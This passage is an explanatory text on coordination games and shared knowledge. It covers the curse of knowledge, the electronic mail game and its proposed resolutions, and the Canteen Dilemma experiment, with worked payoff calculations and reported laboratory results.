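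If *w* is 0, the well-informed person sets the extra information aside completely, as theory requires. If *w* is 1, that person thinks everyone else has it too.

To measure *w*, the experimenters had 51 students at the Wharton business school predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports that stopped at 1979. They then showed the same reports, with the real 1980 figures added, to 32 business students in Chicago, and paid them a dollar for each guess that came within 10 per cent of the first group's average prediction. Although the payment gave the Chicago students a reason to ignore the real figures, their guesses tended to land between the first group's prediction and the actual earnings. Other students who did the same task without seeing the real figures showed no such bias.

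Thirteen of the 32 participants learned the right answer after each guess, but this feedback made no difference. Bias was about half as large when two groups of nine students who knew the real earnings traded assets that paid the earlier group's average prediction. The curse may therefore shrink when people compete, although a pair in a stag hunt has no market to correct their misjudgements.

By this formula, the curse of knowledge could lead a player in a coordination game to join when she should play safe. Ines, at depth 1, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Tom also knows it is a good day, so she should play safe. If she mixes her own knowledge into her estimate of his, with *w* = 0.5, her estimate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Joining then seems to be worth 6.5, so she joins. Any *w* above about 0.29 is enough to change her choice. If Tom knows and makes the same mistake,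 they earn 10 each. If he doesn't know, he plays safe and she earns nothing. Some of the bakers who made hot dog buns after hearing the price privately may have reasoned like this.

Psychologists have found the same bias when adults reason about someone else's false belief, though it is weaker than they first thought. Birch and Bloom, in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), found that adults who know how an event turned out are worse at reasoning about what another person believes about it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), ran seven experiments with large samples and found the same effect, but less than half as big. A study with the original sample size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect that small.

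The curse of knowledge could also explain some of the errors about Edward. In the asymmetrical train story, the reader knows that Sally knows Edward saw the confrontation, but Edward doesn't. A reader who says that Edward is thinking "Sally knows" may have forgotten that he never noticed her glance, without extrapolating anything. In the ringtone story, Edward secretly overhears Sally, so "Sally knows" is false and this mistake is less likely. Comparing the two stories would help to separate the explanations, but De Freitas and colleagues report averages over all three stories. The private video is better evidence of extrapolation, because there too the thought is false and the reader can see that it is.

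### Whether knowing the options helps people match

Players can also differ in how much they know about the options. In a *pure coordination game*, players only need to pick the same option, and the payoff is the same whichever option they match on. They do best by looking for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both of them.

Suppose two people must choose the same town from a list that contains Munich and five small places in Saxony. Someone who has heard only of Munich will pick it, and so will most people. A historian of Saxony has more ways to go wrong, because several of the small towns will seem prominent to her, but she may also know better which town outsiders have heard of. In the working paper *Is knowledge cursed or blessed in pure coordination problems?*, Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2015) asked whether knowledge does more to get in the way of taking the other person's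 perspective or to make the likely focal points clearer.

In *Is knowledge curse or blessing in pure coordination problems?*, Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2019) report that people with more knowledge of the subject, and people with more general knowledge, matched more often in four of the five problems and overall. They suggest this is because knowledgeable people are aware of more of the options that might stand out and know more relevant facts about each one.

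An earlier experiment, *Coordination and Incomplete Information* (Chuah, Hoffmann and Lee, 2004), found the opposite: the more people knew about the options, the worse they did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the effect of knowledge should depend on the list of options. Ignorance helps when the one option a novice recognises is also the one everybody else would choose, but not when the novice recognises none of the options or all of them.

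The curse of knowledge may also do less harm in these games than in the earnings experiment. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, had people estimate what share of novices would know the answers to trivia questions. They looked separately at *calibration*, which is how close the estimates are to the truth, and *resolution*, which is how well the estimates distinguish things that many people know from things that few people know. Only resolution matters much for matching. If the historian believes that 95 per cent of people have heard of Munich and 60 per cent of Görlitz, when the true figures are 80 and 10, she still picks Munich despite her very poor calibration. Calibration does matter for Ines, because she has to decide whether the chance that Tom knows is above one half, and an overestimate can lead her to the wrong answer.

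The 2019 result is a correlation, and people with wide general knowledge may also have other traits that help them match, such as taking more care over the task. To rule this out, experimenters would have to teach a random half of the participants about the options before they play.

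## The electronic mail game

The hikers Agnes and Bertram could add a layer of shared knowledge with every text message and never reach common knowledge. In the electronic mail game, two players can share any finite number of these layers, and careful reasoning still leads them to play safe, as if they had exchanged no messages. Most people would expect the lack of common knowledge to stop mattering after a few messages.

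### The coordinated attack problem

The electronic mail game grew out of an older story. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy they can beat only by attacking together. They communicate by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. The second general then needs to know that the confirmation arrived.

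No plan with a fixed number of messages can guarantee that the two generals act together. Suppose one could, and take the plan that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without receiving it, or the two might act differently. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages.

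The two generals result only rules out guaranteed coordination. Generals who accept a small risk of attacking alone might find one messenger enough. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the players payoffs, so they can take a risk when it is worth taking, but they still fail to coordinate.

### Two states and an automatic exchange

*Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) retells Rubinstein's game as a story about two people who want to see a film together. The good film is either on television or at the cinema, and each person chooses whether to stay home or go out. Let Ines be the one who knows where the film is, and Tom the one who doesn't.

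If both players choose the place where they can see the film, each gains *M*. Anyone who goes to the cinema alone loses *L*, wherever the film is. In all other cases, a player gets 0. Rubinstein assumes that *L* is larger than *M* and that the film is more often on television. With *M* = 10 and *L* = 20, each player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Film on television, partner stays | Film on television, partner goes | Film at cinema, partner stays | Film at cinema, partner goes |
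|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cinema | −20 | 0 | −20 | 10 |

The film is on television with probability 0.51, the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If both players always stay at home, they earn 5.1 on average, but they could earn 10 if the film's location were common knowledge.

Ines's computer emails Tom's if and only if the film is at the cinema. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε, here 0.1, of getting lost, and the exchange ends when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides what to do.

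The depth of the players' shared knowledge that the film is at the cinema equals the number of messages that arrived. At this loss rate, nine messages arrive on average, so the players typically share far more layers of knowledge than anyone could state clearly in one sentence.

### Why both stay at home

When Ines knows that the film is at the cinema, she gets 0 if she stays. If she goes, she gets 10 if Tom goes too and −20 if he doesn't, so she should go only if she thinks he is more than two thirds likely to go. The same holds for Tom once he has received a message. The argument then starts from the lowest message counts and moves up.

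1. Ines's count is 0. The film is on television, so going can never earn her more than staying, and she stays.
2. Tom's count is 0. Either the film is on television (0.51), or it is at the cinema and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The first possibility has a probability of 0.51/0.559, or 91 per cent, and Ines stays at home in that case. Even if she were certain to go in the other, going would lose Tom 17.4 on average. He stays.
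3. Ines's count is 1. She knows that the film is at the cinema, and she has had no confirmation. Either her message got lost (probability 0.1), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that her own message got lost is 0.1/0.19, which is 1/(2 − 0.1), or about 0.53. In that case Tom's count is 0 and he stays. At best, then, he goes with probability 0.47, and going earns her −20 × 0.53 + 10 × 0.47, or about −5.8. She stays.
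4. Tom's count is 1. He knows where the film is, but his confirmation has had no reply. By the same calculation, there is a 53 per cent chance that it got lost, in which case Ines's count is 1 and she stays. So he stays too.

Every later step repeats this one. A player whose count is *n* thinks it more likely than not that the last message they sent failed to arrive, which would put the partner at the count covered in the previous step. If people at that count stay at home, so does this player. Both players therefore stay at home however many messages they exchange.

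Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which Ines stays at home when the film is on television. That condition excludes an odd equilibrium in which both go to the cinema every evening, wherever the film is. The players earn 5.1, as they would without email. A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − ε) is above one half for every ε above 0. They would still earn 5.1 if only one message in a million got lost, but they could earn 10 if messages never got lost.

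Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way, and called the result a paradox. The problem extends beyond his example. Chen and Xiong (2013) prove that players in almost all the models economists use can have nearly identical beliefs about beliefs and still behave very differently in some simple game. The same chain of reasoning can also arise from arrival times, as in the Canteen Dilemma, or from slightly inaccurate measurements of a continuous quantity.

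The automatic confirmations cause the trouble. If the computers stopped after the first email, Ines could go whenever the film was at the cinema, and Tom could go whenever he received her email. On evenings when the film was there, she would earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and he would earn 9. With confirmations, when none arrives, her estimate of the probability that her email was lost rises from 0.1 to 0.53.

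*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* makes a related point with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator emails each of them when the film is at the cinema, and each email independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. A player who gets the email is 90 per cent sure that the other did too, and goes. They meet on 81 per cent of the evenings when the film is showing, although their shared knowledge reaches depth 1 at most. In Rubinstein's game they never meet, even at depth 17. Players need to be confident that their partner will go, and extra layers of knowledge don't necessarily give them that confidence.

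### What the induction assumes

The argument requires that both players update their beliefs exactly and choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge between them.

Ines updates incorrectly if she ignores the missing confirmation. She then still thinks her email had a 90 per cent chance of arriving, and if she expects Tom to act on it, going seems to her to have an expected payoff of 7. This mistake is easy to make, but it has to be fairly large. For going to seem worthwhile, she must put the chance that the email was lost below 33 per cent, when the correct figure is 53 per cent.

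Maximizing expected payoff leads to staying at home only if the loss from going to the cinema alone is large enough. With a loss of 8, if Ines has a count of 1 and expects Tom to go when he has heard from her, her expected payoff from going is −8 × 0.53 + 10 × 0.47, which is slightly above zero. She can therefore go, and the chain of reasoning never starts. In general, the argument for staying at home requires *L* to be at least (1 − ε)*M*, which is 9 here.

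It is much less plausible that the players have common knowledge of each other's reasoning. At a count of 1, Ines has to work out what Tom would do at a count of 0, which depends on what she would do at a count of 0. Each further message on her screen adds two steps, so a count of 17 requires 34. She must also be confident that Tom has taken the steps below hers. Few people in Nagel's number game took more than two steps.

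Suppose Ines is at a count of 1 and believes that Tom goes whenever he has heard from her. If she also thinks there is more than a 37 per cent chance that he would go without having heard, whether through optimism or carelessness, going becomes the better choice. She could therefore understand the whole argument and still reasonably go.

### Players who reason a few steps

Strzalecki analyzes how players behave if each can take only a limited number of steps of reasoning and believes that the partner can take fewer. He changes one payoff, so that a player who goes to the cinema when the film is on television gets a payoff of −20 even if the partner goes too. His level-0 players go to the cinema whatever their message count.

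A level-1 Ines expects Tom to go, so she goes whenever the film is at the cinema. A level-1 Tom goes if he has received a message and otherwise stays home, since the film is probably on television. In the level-k model, a level-2 Ines is certain that Tom is at level 1. When her count is 1, she thinks there is only a 47 per cent chance that he has heard from her, so she goes only if her count is at least 2. In general, a level-*k* Ines goes when her count is above *k*/2, and a level-*k* Tom goes when his is above (*k* − 1)/2. At level 10, she needs six messages and he needs five.

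Each person goes once the message count is high enough, but no count is enough for everyone, because someone could always be at a higher level. In the cognitive hierarchy model, by contrast, one count can be enough for everyone. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 Ines thinks that 40 per cent of the people in Tom's place are at level 0 and go regardless. At a count of 1, she estimates the probability that he will go as 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.40 = 0.68, just above two thirds, so she goes. A level-3 Ines thinks that only 28 per cent are at level 0, so her estimate is 0.62, which is below two thirds, and she waits.

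Once two messages have arrived, both players go. When Tom's count is 1, he knows that only people at level 3 or above would hesitate in Ines's place, and at most 19 per cent of people are at those levels, so he goes whatever his own level. Ines can therefore safely go at a count of 2, whatever her level.

Strzalecki proves that there is a number of messages after which everyone goes, whenever high-level players give enough weight to partners well below their own level. Limits on reasoning don't guarantee this by themselves, since players in the level-k model have limits too. He also shows that the result still holds when some players have no limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know it.

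The result depends heavily on the assumption about level 0. If level-0 players toss a coin, a level-1 player thinks the partner has a 50 per cent chance of going, which is below two thirds, and stays at home. Then everyone at higher levels does too, as in Rubinstein's answer. To avoid this result, Strzalecki needs level-0 players to go with a probability above two thirds. He can also let them stay at home up to some message count and go after it, however high the count is, which seems a more natural description of somebody who doesn't reason much about email.

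### Players who lose count

A player may also follow the induction but skip some of its steps. In *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, Dulleck (2002) calls this rough inductive reasoning and models it as an inability to tell some message counts apart.

Suppose that Ines can't distinguish a count of 5 from a count of 6. When she sees either, her count and Tom's could be 5 and 4, 5 and 5, 6 and 5, or 6 and 6. Tom is at 4 only if her fifth message got lost, and the probability of that is now 0.29, because she has four cases to consider instead of two. If Tom goes at every count from 5 upwards, she is 71 per cent sure that he will go, so she goes. When Tom sees 5, he knows that she is at 5 or 6, so he goes as well, and both go at every higher count.

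Ines can read a count of 17 correctly and still be affected by confusion over a lower pair of counts. She goes at 17 because Tom goes at 16. He goes at 16 because she does, and she goes at 16 because he goes at 15, and so on back to the confused pair. Rubinstein's induction needs every step, so one player's confusion over a single pair of numbers is enough to break it, provided the other player knows about the confusion.

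Dulleck obtains the same effect when the chance of losing track rises with the number of messages, and usually when players count in coarse units, such as every third message. But the paradox returns if both players use the same odd-sized unit and their units overlap in exactly the right way. In all these cases, always staying at home remains an equilibrium, so rough counting makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it. Dulleck doesn't think these forms of confusion are especially intuitive, and he presents them as a way to see what the induction depends on.

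### Messages that people choose to send

People decide whether to reply to an email, and reading and writing take effort. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) makes messages voluntary and costly, and lets players decide how many to pay attention to.

Now Ines and Tom can settle on a single email. She sends it, doesn't wait for an answer and goes, and he goes if he gets it. Nobody checks for a confirmation, so its absence can't worry anyone. But they can also settle on two messages, or ten, and then each goes only after receiving every message that he or she could have received. De Jaegher analyses a slightly altered version of the game and finds that, if the costs are small enough, there is an equilibrium for each length of exchange. On evenings when the film is at the cinema, and leaving out the small costs of the messages, the players earn on average:

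| Messages in a complete exchange | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Whoever receives the last message runs no risk, so Ines would like one confirmation and Tom would prefer none. Both do worse with three messages than with one, yet neither can shorten the exchange alone. If Ines expects Tom to stay at home until he gets her second message, she gains nothing by going without sending it. De Jaegher mentions a rule of contract law that may exist to prevent such long exchanges. Someone who accepts an offer by letter is bound from the moment of posting, and can't later use the lack of an acknowledgement as an excuse.

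Binmore and Samuelson test equilibria for evolutionary stability, which is roughly the ability of a population playing an equilibrium to resist a few people who play differently. An equilibrium in which players ignore messages fails the test, while the single-message equilibrium and the longer ones all pass. *Faulty Communication*, however, shows that the failure to coordinate persists with more realistic timing and more than two players, and suggests that it may also persist when messages are voluntary.

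De Jaegher rules out long exchanges by dropping the assumption that a reply proves receipt, so Tom can say "OK" without having heard anything. To deter him, Ines would have to stay at home and still answer as if nothing were wrong, because her silence would warn him to stay at home too. Answering takes effort and gains her nothing, so the threat isn't credible. An unexpected "OK" also looks less like cheating when sending messages takes effort, since Tom has no reason to send one unless he means to go. Only exchanges of one or two messages survive the standard refinements that formalise these points.

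### What people did in the laboratory

Strzalecki describes an experiment that Colin Camerer reported in 2003, in which people played a version of the email game several times with changing partners and a maximum number of messages. In the early rounds very few people played safe, and nobody did after six or more messages. This is close to what limited reasoning predicts and far from Rubinstein's equilibrium. In later rounds people wanted more and more messages before they would take the risk, until they wanted more than the maximum.

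Strzalecki offers two explanations for the change. People may have revised their beliefs about how far others reason, or they may have had time to think the game through and reason further themselves. The choices are consistent with both. The game also differs from Rubinstein's because it has a maximum number of messages, which allows an equilibrium in which players take the risk after receiving every message they could get.

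Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, ran several versions of Rubinstein's game to test Binmore and Samuelson's prediction that people take more notice of messages when sending them is a choice or has a cost. They found little support for the prediction, and some of their results contradicted it.

This counts against the idea that automatic messages keep people from coordinating. It is weaker evidence against Binmore and Samuelson's theory as a whole, because the theory allows exchanges of many lengths and gives a new pair no way to know which one to expect. Two strangers who would each be happy with a single email may still fail to coordinate if one of them is waiting for a confirmation. Evolutionary stability also describes what can last in a population over a long time, and a laboratory session may be too short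 to show that.

The experiment reveals even less about how deeply people reason. A player who has followed Rubinstein's induction stays at home whatever the message count, but so do a level-1 player who expects the partner to toss a coin and someone who is very averse to losing 20. A player who goes after three messages might be at level 4, might have lost count, or might trust the partner not to overthink the decision.

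## The Canteen Dilemma

In the electronic mail game, players have to interpret a string of messages before deciding what to do. Bolander and colleagues wanted a game with a similar structure that felt more like everyday life, so they replaced the messages with bus arrivals. In their Canteen Dilemma, a player's depth of knowledge depends only on when that player gets to work, and nobody tells the players how deep it is. The game is based on the Conway paradox, a riddle in which two people hold consecutive numbers and each sees only their own.

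### Rules and penalties

Suppose Ines and Tom are colleagues who always arrive at work ten minutes apart, in either order, and each knows only their own arrival time. If Ines arrives at 8:40, Tom arrives at 8:30 or 8:50. They like to meet for coffee in the canteen, but they have time only if both arrive before 9:00. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. Each chooses the canteen or the office without communicating with the other.

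Each player then says how certain they are that the colleague made the same choice. The experimenters turn the answer into a probability *e* and use it to calculate a penalty, which comes off a starting bonus of $10:

- If both go to the canteen in time, the penalty is −ln *e*.
- If both go to their offices, it is −2 ln *e*, or twice as much.
- If they miscoordinate, it is −2 ln(1 − *e*).

If anyone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later, both players pay the penalty for miscoordination. In dollars, the penalties are as follows.

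| Stated certainty | *e* | Both in canteen | Both in offices | Miscoordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | 50% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Slightly certain | 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| Somewhat certain | 75% | 0.29 | 0.58 | 2.77 |
| Quite certain | 87.5% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 4.16 |
| Very certain | 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 9.21 |

A player who is very certain loses a cent or two if right and almost the whole bonus if wrong.

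Online participants played up to ten rounds with the same colleague and had about a minute for each choice. After each round they saw both arrival times and both choices, so they could learn from their mistakes. The game ended early if either player ran out of money, and players kept whatever they had left at the end.

### Why only "always office" is safe

If both players always go to their offices, they never miscoordinate. If they also say they are very certain, each loses 2 cents a round and finishes ten rounds with $9.80. Bolander and colleagues prove that no other strategy rules out miscoordination. Suppose Ines goes to the canteen when she arrives at 8:30.

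1. Tom might be arriving at 8:40 that day, so he has to go to the canteen at 8:40 as well.
2. When Tom arrives at 8:40, Ines might be arriving at 8:50, so she has to go to the canteen at 8:50.
3. When Ines arrives at 8:50, Tom might be arriving at 9:00, so he has to go to the canteen at 9:00, when it is too late.

The same chain of reasoning applies to any earlier arrival time, but it takes more steps. It resembles the induction over messages in the email game, with ten-minute intervals in place of messages.

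Many people don't accept this even after someone explains it to them. If Ines arrives at 8:30, she knows that Tom will be there by 8:40, which leaves plenty of time for coffee. But if Tom arrives at 8:40, he has to consider that she might arrive at 8:50, and if she did, she would have to consider that he might arrive at 9:00.

A natural compromise is a cut-off strategy of going to the canteen before a certain time and to the office after it. If both players use the same cut-off, they miscoordinate whenever one arrives just before it and the other just after. There is exactly one such pair of neighbouring times, wherever the cut-off is. So a cut-off of 8:30 is no safer than one just before 9:00, and it sends the players to the canteen less often.

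This is roughly how Bolander and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy must be either always going to the office or going to the canteen whenever one arrives before 9:00. The proof uses only the ranking of the three outcomes. Which strategy is better depends on the sizes of the penalties and the number of early arrival times.

### What the two strategies pay

Bolander and colleagues compare the two strategies over a single round, for players who always say they are very certain. Always going to the office leaves each player with $9.98 of the original $10. Going to the canteen only when arriving before 9:00 leaves each with $8.46 on average, because in one case out of six the players arrive at 8:50 and 9:00 and each loses $9.21.

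That figure assumes arrivals between 8:10 and 9:10. The players' screens showed a range starting at 8:00, which makes seven pairs of times and raises the average to $8.67. With penalties like these, going to the canteen before 9:00 would be the better strategy only if people could arrive more than six days early.

The comparison is a little unfair to the canteen strategy, though, because players using it should not claim to be very certain at 8:50. Their chance of matching is one half at 8:50 and 9:00. If they say they are very uncertain at those times and very certain at others, the penalty formula gives the following averages.

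| Strategy | Stated certainty | Arrivals from 8:10 | Arrivals from 8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always office | Very certain | $9.98 | $9.98 |
| Canteen before 9:00 | Very certain | $8.46 | $8.67 |
| Canteen before 9:00 | Adjusted at 8:50 and 9:00 | $9.59 | $9.65 |

Always choosing the office is still better, but by less than 40 cents a round. Most of the original gap came from misplaced certainty rather than from going to the canteen.

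### From arrival time to depth

The relevant fact for both players is whether they both have time for coffee. If Ines arrives at 8:50, she knows that she has time, but Tom may arrive at 9:00, which is too late. Bolander and colleagues call this private knowledge. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that Tom has time too, since he arrives by 8:50, and they count this as shared knowledge to depth 1. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that Tom knows that they both have time, which is depth 2.

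| Own arrival | Colleague's possible arrivals | Depth the player can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | 8:40, 9:00 | none |
| 8:40 | 8:30, 8:50 | 1 |
| 8:30 | 8:20, 8:40 | 2 |
| 8:20 | 8:10, 8:30 | 3 |
| 8:10 | 8:00, 8:20 | 4 |

Each ten minutes adds one layer, and no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge.

At 8:40, Ines is in much the same position as in the stag hunt at depth 1. She knows the joint project is good today, but she doesn't know whether Tom knows it, because he wouldn't if he came at 8:50. The baker who heard the price privately was in the same position.

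### A cut-off is not a level of reasoning

The penalties don't justify inferring a player's level of reasoning from their cut-off. Under that inference, someone who goes to the canteen at 8:50 would be at level 0, someone who first switches to the canteen at 8:40 would be at level 1, and so on for earlier times. The following calculation isn't in the paper by Bolander and colleagues, but it uses only their penalty formula and the fact that they drew the arrival times at random.

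Suppose that Tom goes to the canteen whenever there is time, and that Ines arrives at 8:50. Tom is equally likely to be at 8:40, in which case he goes to the canteen, or at 9:00, in which case he goes to his office. Whatever Ines does, she miscoordinates half the time, so she should say that she is very uncertain. Her penalties are then:

| Ines at 8:50 | Tom at 8:40, in the canteen | Tom at 9:00, in his office | Average |
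|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Office | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

She loses the same amount if she misses Tom in either room, but she loses less if they meet in the canteen than if they both choose the office. The canteen is therefore her best response. This holds even if she reports being very certain, although the advantage is then only half a cent.

If level-0 players go to the canteen whenever there is time, the best response for level-1 players is to do the same, and so on at every higher level, so even players who arrive at 8:50 go to the canteen rather than the office.

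Starting from a more cautious rule doesn't help. Suppose Tom goes to the canteen up to 8:30 and to his office from 8:40. If Ines arrives at 8:40, he arrives at 8:30 or 8:50, so she again has an even chance of missing him, and the canteen is again better. Her best response is a cut-off ten minutes later than his. Repeating this step moves the cut-off towards 9:00, whereas the proof that only the office is safe moves it earlier.

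Bolander and colleagues suggest that the office seems best at 8:50 because miscoordination is so expensive. But the office protects Ines only if Tom goes to his office too. The Canteen Dilemma has no option like hunting small animals in the stag hunt, which earns a player 5 whatever the partner does. "Always office" is safe if both players adopt it, but a player who adopts it alone may lose a lot of money.

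The calculation is consistent with the formal analysis. Both strategies that survive that analysis are equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone, but always going to the office pays more. Players who start out going to the canteen need to switch together, and they aren't allowed to discuss it.

### What people did

Bolander and colleagues ran the main experiment in early 2019 with 714 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers from the United States and Canada. Each received $2 for taking part, plus whatever remained of the $10. Seventeen quit early, and the experimenters excluded them and their partners from the analysis, leaving 680 people.

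The researchers also ran the game with two classes at the Technical University of Denmark. The first had 80 students in a course on artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems, who had already learned something about social cognition. The second had 42 students in an introductory course on artificial intelligence. The students played up to 30 rounds with an imaginary $30, although the first class could win prizes.

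| | Online workers | Multi-agent class | Introductory class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 680 | 80 | 42 |
| Maximum rounds | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Average rounds played | 6.3 | 27.0 | 24.1 |
| Lost the whole bonus | 52.8% | 17.5% | 31.0% |
| Average penalty per round | $1.59 | $0.83 | $0.98 |

The online workers kept $2.36 of their $10 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs (14 per cent) finished ten rounds with any bonus left. The students did better, but comparing the shares who lost everything exaggerates the difference, because one confident mistake costs a worker $9.21 of the $10, while a student could make three such mistakes and still have money left. The average penalty per round is a fairer comparison, and the students' was a little over half the workers'.

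In all three groups, nearly everyone who arrived early went to the canteen, and nearly everyone who arrived at 9:00 or later went to the office. About 90 per cent of those arriving at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about 50 per cent of those arriving at 8:50. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs miscoordinated.

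Guessing at 8:50 is no riskier overall than following a rule. Two players who always go to the canteen when they arrive before 9:00 miscoordinate whenever the arrivals are 8:50 and 9:00, which is one of the seven possible pairs of arrival times. If whoever arrives at 8:50 tosses a coin instead, they miscoordinate half the time in two of the seven pairs, so the overall rate is also one in seven. At that rate, two players have about a 21 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without a mistake.

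### Why people didn't learn to use the office

The share choosing the canteen stayed around 90 per cent at 8:40 and around 50 per cent at 8:50 throughout the game, even over the students' 30 rounds. Bolander and colleagues had expected that heavy losses might teach people to choose the office more often at these times, and perhaps eventually at every time.

Online workers who had experienced miscoordination chose the canteen somewhat less often, but this didn't raise their payoffs because later miscoordinations happened at earlier arrival times. Students didn't change their choices significantly after miscoordination, although they became less certain around the critical times.

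Going to the canteen may have been the better choice given how others played, so people who kept doing it were not necessarily failing to learn. Suppose a player arrives at 8:50 and their colleague behaves like the average participant. The colleague has arrived at 8:40 half the time and then goes to the canteen with probability 0.9, so the chance of meeting there is 45 per cent. If the player chooses the rating "very uncertain", the canteen costs $1.07 on average and the office $1.39. By the same formula, the canteen remains the better choice as long as a colleague at 8:40 goes there more than about 56 per cent of the time.

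A player who understood the proof and acted on it when their colleague did not would have done badly. At 8:20, for instance, this player would go to the office while the colleague would almost certainly go to the canteen. The player could say "very uncertain" and lose only $1.39, but a colleague who was very certain would lose $9.21, and a second loss of that size would end the game.

People's stated certainty looks much more like a mistake. Most players who arrived at 8:40 were highly confident they would meet their colleague. But the colleague arrived at 8:50 half the time, and players who arrived then chose the canteen only half the time. Even if a colleague who arrived at 8:30 always went to the canteen, the chance of meeting would be only about 75 per cent. A player who said "very certain" should have expected to lose $2.31, compared with $0.84 for "slightly certain".

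The instructions were slightly misleading here, because they told players to minimise their losses by giving honest estimates. Office matches cost twice as much as canteen matches, so an honest estimate doesn't always minimise losses. Someone at 8:40 with a true 75 per cent chance can expect to lose less by saying "slightly certain" than "somewhat certain". Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't strictly reward honesty. The flaw is small compared with the cost of saying "very certain".

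Online workers lost $1.59 a round, more than four times the 35 cents that a pair would lose by going to the canteen before 9:00 and adjusting their certainty at 8:50 and 9:00. So the losses mostly show that people were far too confident about what their colleagues would do, not that they should have stayed in their offices.

### What people said about safety

After the game, the experimenters asked participants to imagine agreeing with the colleague beforehand on a time at which it is safe to go to the canteen. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Fewer than 4 per cent chose the correct answer, "There is no such time", a share Bolander and colleagues describe as close to the margin of random error.

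They also asked people to imagine arriving at 8:10 and say whether it would then be common knowledge between them and their colleague that the canteen was safe, "that is, you both arrived before 9:00 am". Eighty-nine per cent said yes. Strictly, the answer is no, because an arrival at 8:10 gives only depth 4.

Both questions have weaknesses. In the first, "safe" could mean "safe enough" to someone who doesn't expect certainty in a game. The second practically supplies its own definition of common knowledge, and by that definition yes is the right answer for a player who arrives at 8:10, because both players arrived before 9:00 and both know it.

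### A version with cards

For the revised 2025 version of the paper, Bolander and colleagues also had 12 students play face to face with playing cards, then interviewed them. Each player got a card from 2 to 10, and the two players' numbers always differed by one. Each player then hid a white or black stone in one hand, and both opened their hands at the same time.

The white stone stands for the canteen and the black one for the office. Each player earns $1 if both choose black, and $2 if both choose white and both cards are below 9. If the stones don't match, or if both players choose white when either card is a 9 or a 10, both lose everything they have earned so far. The game lasts 15 rounds, and the money is imaginary.

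An 8 in this game is like an arrival at 8:50, and a 7 is like an arrival at 8:40. The penalty is harsher than in the online game because one mistake can erase fourteen rounds of earnings. The penalty also makes the best strategy change over time. Two players who always choose black finish with $15. If all pairs of cards are equally likely, two players who choose white on every card below 9 finish with $11.25 on average.

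At the start, however, they have little to lose. If they mean to choose black in all later rounds, choosing white below 9 for one more round pays on average as long as they have less than $5. Several students had worked out something similar. They said they took risks early and played more black stones once they had a lot of money, and one suggested agreeing to play only black after the halfway point.

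No pair seems to have played black from the beginning. The students mostly set their limit at 6 or 7 (8:30 or 8:40), and several lowered it after a miscoordination. In one pair, a student with a 6 had chosen white without considering that a partner with a 7 might worry about an 8. After that, the pair usually played black on 6 and 7 and never lost their money again.

Some students worked out the whole chain of reasoning. One said there isn't really a number at which to switch, since "it would just keep going backwards". This student still always chose white with a 4 or a 5, reasoning that the partner would never think so many steps ahead. Another made the same point about moving the cutoff, and a third said black was dangerous because a partner would probably choose white.

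A student asked about holding a 3 said it was common knowledge that both cards were below 8. When the interviewer asked whether this meant common knowledge in the sense of logic or of common sense, the student chose logic. The student argued that the partner would have at most a 4 and could think the student had at most a 5, and took the reasoning only one step further, to 6.

These interviews give a better idea of people's reasoning than the online data do, but they are hard to generalise from. The students spoke in small groups and could hear each other's answers, the interviewers explained parts of the argument along the way, and some students had studied logic.

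### The curse of shared knowledge

Bolander and colleagues attribute their results to a *curse of shared knowledge*. As soon as people have some shared knowledge, they expect to be able to coordinate, and after a few layers they can no longer tell shared knowledge from common knowledge. People who can't follow the reasoning to the end therefore become confident that they are safe, rather than unsure. De Freitas and colleagues' recursion extrapolation is nearly the same idea, applied to judgements about other people.

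The sharp change between 8:50 and 8:40 fits this explanation. Players cared whether the colleague also had time, since otherwise they would have gone to the canteen at 8:50 too. But they treated all arrivals at 8:40 or earlier almost alike. Their certainty rose slowly as arrival times went from 8:50 back to 8:10, so they distinguished somewhat between a few layers and many.

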